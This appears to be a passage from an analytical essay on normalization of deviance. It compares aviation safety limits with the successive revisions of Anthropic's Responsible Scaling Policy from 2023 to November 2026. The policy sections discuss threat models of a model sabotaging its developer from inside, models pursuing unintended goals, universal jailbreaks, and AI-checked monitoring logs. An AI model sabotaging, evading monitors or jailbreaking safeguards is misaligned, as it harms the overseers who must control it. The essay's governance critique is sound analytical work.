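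Skipping the check is harmless as long as the lock is off, so the pilots' habit had caused them no trouble until then. The aircraft also had a backup, a mechanical stop meant to keep the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees with the lock on. When investigators tested nine other jets of the same model, the throttles moved three to four times that far. Gulfstream had shown that the stop met the rules by having engineers review the drawings, but had never tested whether it worked.

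Nobody had approved skipping the checks, so Bedford looks more like Snook's practical drift than the signed decisions Vaughan studied at NASA. The case is useful as evidence because the NTSB, which could find no data on how often other crews did the check, then asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out.

The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the flight-control check before 15.62 percent of flights and none of it before 2.03 percent, a total of 25,381 take-offs without a complete check.

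Sandman wanted this comparison for the tank. Incomplete checks were common among crews, so a single one would have predicted a crash poorly. But the Bedford pilots left the check incomplete more than five times as often as the average in the study. Anyone who had looked at their recorder data before the accident could have seen that they were unusual. The comparison would be stronger if the association had published rates for individual crews, since some crews included in its average may have been just as bad.

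The crash did little to change this behaviour. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.80 percent before the accident to 1.47 percent after, though an exceptionally bad January 2013 raised the earlier average. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58 percent in the three months after it.

NBAA could use data only from operators that monitored their flights, about 1 percent of business operators. Those operators were probably more careful than most, so the true rate was probably higher. The study also covers too short a period to show whether crews had gradually abandoned the check or had never done it reliably, so it is evidence of widespread deviance but not of drift.

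Evidence from other industries has a different weakness. It comes from studies that applied the idea of normalization of deviance, and researchers are more likely to apply an idea where it seems to fit. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 qualitative review of 33 such studies, by Nejc Sedlar and three colleagues, for similar dynamics in five industries. The review supports the view that the pattern is not unique to NASA, but it cannot show how common the pattern is or how often it leads to disaster.

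None of this research tracks a large number of written limits over time to see which changes did harm. Until someone does that, an outsider has to judge each change on its merits.

### Five questions about a changed limit

Some limits ought to be relaxed. In 1953 American regulators restricted twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of a suitable airport. Piston engines often failed, and a twin that lost one had only one left. Jet engines turned out to be far more reliable, and the FAA began allowing suitable twins to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. The limit had tripled in about three years, to the benefit of the airlines and manufacturers that had lobbied for the change. From a distance this looks a lot like drift. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

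1. Was there a written limit before the change?
2. Does the new evidence concern the hazard itself, or only survival so far, cost, or what rivals are doing?
3. Do the people making the change compare it with the original limit, or only with the last version?
4. Who approved the change, and how independent were they of those who wanted it?
5. Did the organization announce the change, and does it expire?

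Without a written limit, nobody can measure how far an organization has moved. The airlines had a limit in minutes, and NASA had a specification that prohibited foam from hitting the shuttle. The limit's purpose also matters, because some limits are partly arbitrary, such as the NRC's 31 December deadline for reactor inspections.

The hazard under the twin-engine rule was engine failure, which the FAA measured directly. To fly 120 minutes from an airport, an aircraft type needed engines that shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours of running. For 180 minutes, the limit was about once in 50,000 hours. A shutdown counted against the engine even if the aircraft landed safely on the other one, whereas NASA had counted a safe landing with a damaged seal as evidence in the seal's favour. Airlines could also collect most of these data on ordinary routes close to airports, before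 taking the risk that the rule was meant to control.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a related test for a series of policy revisions. The revisions should follow new safety information if the organization is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. They call this only a partial test, and timing can mislead. Airlines wanted the longer routes to save fuel and time, but the engines were also more reliable. A company may also have good safety evidence when a rival happens to launch a product. A more informative test is whether the evidence would have justified the change if there had been no rival.

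To answer the third question, we have to look at the chance of losing both engines, which the original 60-minute rule was meant to limit. That chance can fall even as the permitted diversion grows to 180 minutes. Suppose each engine has a chance r of shutting down in any hour. On a flight of T hours, the chance that one of the two stops is about 2rT. The chance that the other then stops during a diversion of d hours is about rd, so the chance of losing both is about 2r²Td.

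On an eight-hour flight with the longest permitted diversion, this gives a risk of about 1 in 12 million under the 1985 standard and 1 in 50 million under the 1988 standard. The longest permitted diversion increased by half, but the calculated risk fell by about three-quarters because the engines had to be more reliable. NASA's engineers could not offer a similar calculation for the O-rings. Their erosion limit had risen from zero to 0.090 inch, although the joint had not changed.

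The calculation assumes that the two engines fail for unrelated reasons. In 2001 a twin-engine Air Transat jet lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak, and its pilots glided it to a landing in the Azores. The FAA had anticipated shared causes of this general kind and required airlines to guard against making the same maintenance error on both engines. Still, a figure like 1 in 50 million covers only the failures that someone thought to include.

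The FAA, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, approved the longer routes. It assessed each combination of aircraft and engine, as well as each airline's maintenance and operations. This was better than the arrangement for the booster seals, where Lawrence Mulloy both managed the project and waived its launch constraint. But formal independence is not enough. The NRC was independent of FirstEnergy and still gave way over the inspection, and the FAA later delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. So it also helps to know whether the people who approved a change had the relevant facts, and whether they had ever refused a change.

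The FAA also published its criteria, so pilots, rival manufacturers and outside engineers could criticize them. Its approvals had no fixed end date, but they depended on engines continuing to meet the standard, and the agency could withdraw them if shutdowns became more frequent. Boeing, by contrast, expanded MCAS without telling the pilots who would have to respond if it failed.

Davis-Besse is a mixed case on this last question. The NRC was slow to explain the delay it had granted, but the delay had a definite end date. An expiry date protects people only if renewing the permission requires a new justification. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for one flight at a time, but he did so six times in a row.

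## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to early 2026: successive small revisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it three times between October 2024 and May 2025. It has kept every version online with a log of the main changes, so anyone can compare new wording with both the original and the previous version.

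### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

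Each level had its own safeguard requirements. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could not steal them without significant expense. It would release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

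If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months in case better tools or further training had made a model more capable. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The tests were supposed to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering them could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still have a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

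Nobody had yet built a model that belonged at the higher levels, so Anthropic promised only to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on." That way it would always know which warning signs to look for in its next model. Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company accountable.

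### October 2024: four shortfalls and a longer interval

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates:

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
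| It replaced its sample autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous rule may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Evaluations in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts |

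Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and "more flexibility" in its policies. In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the rule. NASA had similarly responded to unexpected O-ring erosion by adopting a limit that allowed for it. But Anthropic's lapses involved procedure rather than physical damage, and Anthropic reported them itself.

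A three-day delay does not by itself justify doubling the interval between tests. Anthropic's better argument was that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, though this is evidence about the quality of the tests, not the danger of the models. A fourfold increase in compute still triggered new tests, so the longer interval mattered mainly for improvements made after training. These could now build up for six months, plus about another month while Anthropic completed its assessment.

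Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also removed one of the two original routes to ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of autonomy tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts at a task counted as a pass. The new version made this test a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still working out the threats, and no longer believed that these abilities called for ASL-3. This reason at least concerns the hazard, but the changelog gives no evidence for the change of mind.

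Anthropic replaced the old threshold with one for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It defined a dramatic speedup as two years of such growth in a single year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

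Version 2.0 tightened other parts of the policy:

- Anthropic now had to make a positive case, in a written Capability Report, that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed.
- It had to write a similar report on its safeguards and reapprove them at least once a year.
- It set out protections for staff who reported violations, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.
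- About once a year, it would pay an outside party to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

The first of these puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. NASA's managers failed to do this when engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. The change also makes the policy harder to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a model passed half of a list of tasks, but whether the model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold depends on who is judging. Anthropic gave that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. It argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

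In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. In a version 2.0 footnote that deserved more attention than the company gave it, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

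Anthropic did not mention the footnote in its summary of the version's most notable changes. It gave other reasons for its 2025 revisions, so there is no sign that it relied on the footnote then. But it had made competitors' behaviour an explicit ground for weakening its safeguards, even though that behaviour is not evidence that a model is safe.

### March 2025: more thresholds, different safeguards

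Version 2.0 had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective 31 March, named this threshold CBRN-3 and added a higher one, CBRN-4. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, for example by enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approach the work of a world-class team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left the details for later.

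Version 2.1 also split the AI research threshold in two. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. Version 2.0 had required at least ASL-3 security for both and said that Anthropic expected to need more, especially for acceleration. Version 2.1 raised the requirement for AI R&D-5 to at least ASL-4 security. For AI R&D-4, it kept the ASL-3 requirement but dropped the expectation of anything stronger.

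Anthropic also revised what it would have to show about the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It had previously expected to need "a strong affirmative case" about this risk. In version 2.1, it committed to writing an affirmative case for AI R&D-4 and listed the kinds of evidence the case would contain, but it dropped the word "strong" and a phrase about accountability for the reasoning. Whether this made the policy stricter depends on how much the firmer commitment matters compared with the less demanding description of the case.

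### May 2025: which insiders count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May and changed one footnote, about employees who might steal a model's weights. The company called the revision minor. It looks larger beside the original text:

| Version | Insiders covered by ASL-3 security | Insiders excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Insider-threat programs with "multi-party controls", tested by a dedicated security team | None named |
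| 2.0 and 2.1 (2024–2025) | "Most insider risk" | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "Basic insider risk" | "Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covered any insider who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or who could ask for temporary access. The ASL-3 standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

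In its changelog, Anthropic justified this by describing how harm would happen. For CBRN-3, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. For AI R&D-4, the main concern was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which would not require theft.

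The second argument is sound but limited. The first is weaker, because a single employee could publish stolen weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could not recall copied weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. It acknowledged in the same policy that anyone able to retrain a model could probably remove its safeguards easily.

The timing also invites suspicion, because on 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic did not state in the changelog whether its controls would have met the old wording. They may have gone further than the new wording required, since in October 2024 the company had said it planned to make access to the weights temporary and subject to approval by more than one person, but that plan was explicitly non-binding. The public record would look much the same whether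 Anthropic needed the change to meet its own standard on time or had simply thought harder about the threat.

Anthropic handled the rest of ASL-3 more cautiously. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing these safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. It then activated them for Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic described the activation as precautionary, but it was also following its own rule. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the stronger safeguards apply when the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Uncertainty led Anthropic to add protection, whereas at Davis-Besse the regulator had let the reactor keep running without knowing the condition of its nozzles.

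### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it placed a model under ASL-3, which it did with Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that the current policy did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Under that revision, an ASL meant a set of safeguards rather than a type of model.

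This reply does not settle the matter. Even in version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that an ASL referred primarily to a set of safety measures. In version 2.0, it still promised to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and to test any ASL-3 model against them before release. In version 2.1, 52 days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic abandoned the general commitment to define each level before reaching the one below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

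After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was a better answer, because the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds both required ASL-4 safeguards. But in 2023 the company had also promised to work out "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and the policy did not include them. The policy also barely described the safeguards: ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, and further details would follow. Anthropic had kept part of its 2023 promise and formally withdrawn the rest shortly before it mattered.

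Obsolete also corrected its article, which had suggested that Anthropic dropped the commitment without saying so. The company had explained the change in a document linked from its list of versions. The list itself did not highlight the change, so someone who read only the summary of version 2.1 would have learned that Anthropic had adopted a new commitment, but not that it had dropped an old one.

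The spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, and pointed to its formal process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This is a real check, but the two people who propose changes to the limits also decide whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Trust only advises on revisions, though it was also supposed to gain the power to choose most of the board. Obsolete, citing reporting by TIME, noted that the Trust should have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025.

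### February 2026: a threshold that became hard to rule out

By early 2026, the difficulty had shifted from wording the policy to applying it. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It had given the same warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

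The policy had offered an easier way to rule out the AI research thresholds, which was to test whether a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own. A model that failed was clearly not ready to replace a researcher. Once a model passes, Anthropic has to judge the threshold itself, and it is hard to test whether a model can "fully automate the work" of a junior researcher. A model might write most of a researcher's code and still be unable to notice that an experiment is pointless.

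Anthropic responded by producing more evidence than its determination required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published a version of the Opus 4.6 report with the February statement. The report's purpose was similar to that of the affirmative case required at AI R&D-4, which must identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company has reduced them.

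Declaring the AI R&D-4 threshold crossed would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had first activated nine months earlier, and a document much like the report it was already writing. This counts against the idea that the company was simply avoiding an inconvenient threshold. Still, it had decided differently on Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. In February 2026, Anthropic found AI R&D-4 increasingly hard to rule out, but ruled it out anyway and offered the report as an additional precaution.

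The policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the capability threshold unless there was "strong evidence" that it lacked the relevant skills. Subjective assessments can be strong evidence, for example if many researchers who use a model every day agree that it could not do a colleague's job. But those researchers were judging their own employer's model, and the policy did not specify how much doubt was acceptable. Two weeks after the statement, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which ended the pause commitment in its original form.

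## Anthropic's scaling policy since February 2026: the pause commitment replaced

Under versions 1.0 to 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. The first covers protections Anthropic plans to put in place regardless of its competitors. The second contains more demanding protections that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

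### What version 3.0 kept and added

The two lists are nearly the same for the threshold on help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which first led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as before and also expected to meet the industry standard.

The two lists differ greatly for AI that automates research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that not even a state-backed team could use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe, and for controls that would stop a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on using the model. Anthropic's list for itself consists mostly of projects: ambitious security research, central logs of AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and better tests of its models and safeguards.

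Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, an ability that Anthropic had found hard to rule out in Opus 4.6 earlier that month. A new threshold for sabotage partly overlaps with the old one. It applies to models that a company relies on heavily and that plausibly have the ability to undermine safety. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports.

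In these Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. The second new requirement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other protections. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress on these goals, but they are not binding. Anthropic also kept many of its earlier procedures for staff reports and outside checks.

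A promise to delay survives in an appendix, under conditions that depend on competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the wording of version 3.4, Anthropic will hold back such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
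- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither covers the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to address, a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, but it did not promise to.

### The argument from competition

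Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

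In its announcement, Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since the research organization RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible."

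Anthropic says it could have solved the last problem by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option. NASA's engineers kept calling the O-rings safe by changing what counted as acceptable damage, whereas Anthropic left the demanding standard in print and admitted that it might not meet it. But a pause commitment matters most when the safeguards are too hard to build in time, so if that difficulty is a reason to drop the commitment, it would never have held when it was needed.

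An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This argument is stronger than any comparable one would have been at NASA, because grounding the shuttle removed the danger from the shuttle, while a pause at Anthropic would leave every other company's models in use. But any developer can make the same argument, and each one that continues gives the others a reason to continue too.

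Each major rewrite of the policy has also given more weight to competitors' behaviour. Anthropic addressed it only in a footnote in 2024, then reorganized the whole policy around it in 2026. Neither change was based on evidence that the models had become less dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a different reason in his own post about version 3.0. He argued that the old kind of commitment pressures a company to declare that its models lack dangerous capabilities. People interpreting an ambiguous test know that work must stop if they conclude the model has crossed a threshold.

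The Columbia case supports him, since NASA's managers declined to record the October 2002 foam loss as an anomaly when doing so could have held up the next launch. But the accident board wanted to take that decision away from the people who needed to launch, rather than make anomalies less consequential. Anthropic reduced the consequences and left the decision with its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

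### Broken promises and a second framework

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argued that it rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also thought Anthropic should at least try to meet the standards it recommends to others.

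Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would revise the policy, so nobody could reasonably have expected the wording to stay fixed. But it had also called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature, so someone who took a job there because of that commitment has a fair complaint. In the new version, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, and it has published them, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he writes that nothing in that version is a commitment.

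His description fits the Roadmap better. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that at the threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals. The company accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, but the goals are not "hard commitments." So at its most serious threshold, Anthropic has not promised to have safeguards in place, only to work on them.

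Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting legal requirements such as those of SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks. Keeping it separate from the scaling policy makes practical sense because the law defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term more broadly. The separation also means that the policy with the more ambitious safety goals remains what Anthropic describes as voluntary.

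Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the scaling policy. He complained that it "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This would be a serious gap, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company perhaps months before any customer can use it.

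Calvin's complaint was part of a longer list that also included the lost pause commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing things the company had done to its own disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these had disadvantaged the company, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. These actions are evidence about the company's intentions, but Calvin was asking what it would be obliged to do if those intentions changed.

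### Two thresholds reworded

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted something from a public report. But it also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, which Anthropic explained by citing security and its rapid growth. Anyone without access still gets a version with few redactions, but the redacted material may include facts that matter to the risk assessment.

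The more important changes concern two thresholds:

| Threshold | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, for weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
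| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

On 26 May, version 3.3 made the weapons threshold stricter by extending it to less destructive weapons, but looser by requiring more of a model to reach it. The February threshold required only that a model give significant help. A model must now enable a team to carry out the whole process, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that made such a team much faster but could not replace the specialist could have crossed the February threshold without crossing the new one.

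Anthropic's stated reason was to "better track the threat model of concern." That reason concerns the hazard, and it is plausible if a shortage of experts is what prevents such attacks. But the February announcement had described biological tests as too ambiguous to show whether a risk was high or low. Requiring a model to replace an expert completely makes it easier for a company to conclude that ambiguous results fall short.

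Anthropic changed the research threshold in April and July. In the changelog for version 3.1, it called the April revision "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold. The July revision, in version 3.4, defined a doubled rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better methods normally made training nine times more effective each year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

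Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In February, the comparison was with the period from 2018 to 2024. Using the fastest sustained rate as a baseline probably makes the threshold harder to meet, since that rate cannot be lower than the average over the same period.

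Anthropic also explicitly excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5 without AI, and AI tools bring it back up to 10, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. But the overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold has not been crossed. This exclusion makes sense if the danger is a runaway acceleration, but less sense if the danger is that people no longer understand research done mostly by machines, which could happen at a steady pace.

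One change made the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic would count a doubling that it expected, as well as one it had already observed.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed both new thresholds among the changes to its policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic also reported there that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research section with access to the complete text and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

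A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the limit, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so the decision depended on judgement, much as it had with Opus 4.6. The timing of the July revision resembles that of May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to apply it. The timing does not prove a motive in either case, but Anthropic was defining its limit while its own data were approaching it.

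### November 2026: the threshold is met

On 5 November METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and the policy's wording that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

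Anthropic had invited the study and given METR access to sensitive data. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on how the company measured up to its policy. He also defended heavy redactions, saying that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions left outsiders unable to check some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

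Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its sale of shares on the stock market. Zinner compared the successive versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the prospectus to add that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

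The day before that filing, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the pace of the company's research. But the rules on outside review and delay depend on the term "highly capable", which the policy defines by whether a model crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November determination brought the review requirement into force. The promise to delay also covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop, but only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

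Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for test scores, which can confirm that research has sped up only after the faster research has happened. But the public cannot judge the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Just before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its scaling policy, according to an AI-written summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This activation mainly required work that Anthropic had planned since February, whereas activating ASL-3 had meant switching to stronger protections. One of the measures, a system for finding jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters could, had been completed on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule,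 according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Version 2.2 required security at ASL-4 or above, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it did not allow Anthropic to continue without the required safeguards. It defined dramatic acceleration differently, so Anthropic might not have met the definition in November. If it had, the company would have had to have that security in place or hold the model back. Under version 3.4, comparable security is a recommendation to the industry.

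Critics used the stock market launch to make this point. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its charge begins, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories objected to the removal of the pause commitment.

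The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, condemned Anthropic the same day for racing towards AI that can build itself. Its chairman, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. Anthropic's filing partly supports the second part of his accusation. According to Mint, it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. In the same filing, Anthropic also warns investors that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of the process.

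The evidence is mixed on whether the share sale, which raised about $81 billion, created production pressure that influenced Anthropic's decisions that month. Anthropic declared a danger threshold met nine days before trading began, which does not look like an attempt to hide bad news. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and rapid self-improvement can attract investors as well as alarm them.

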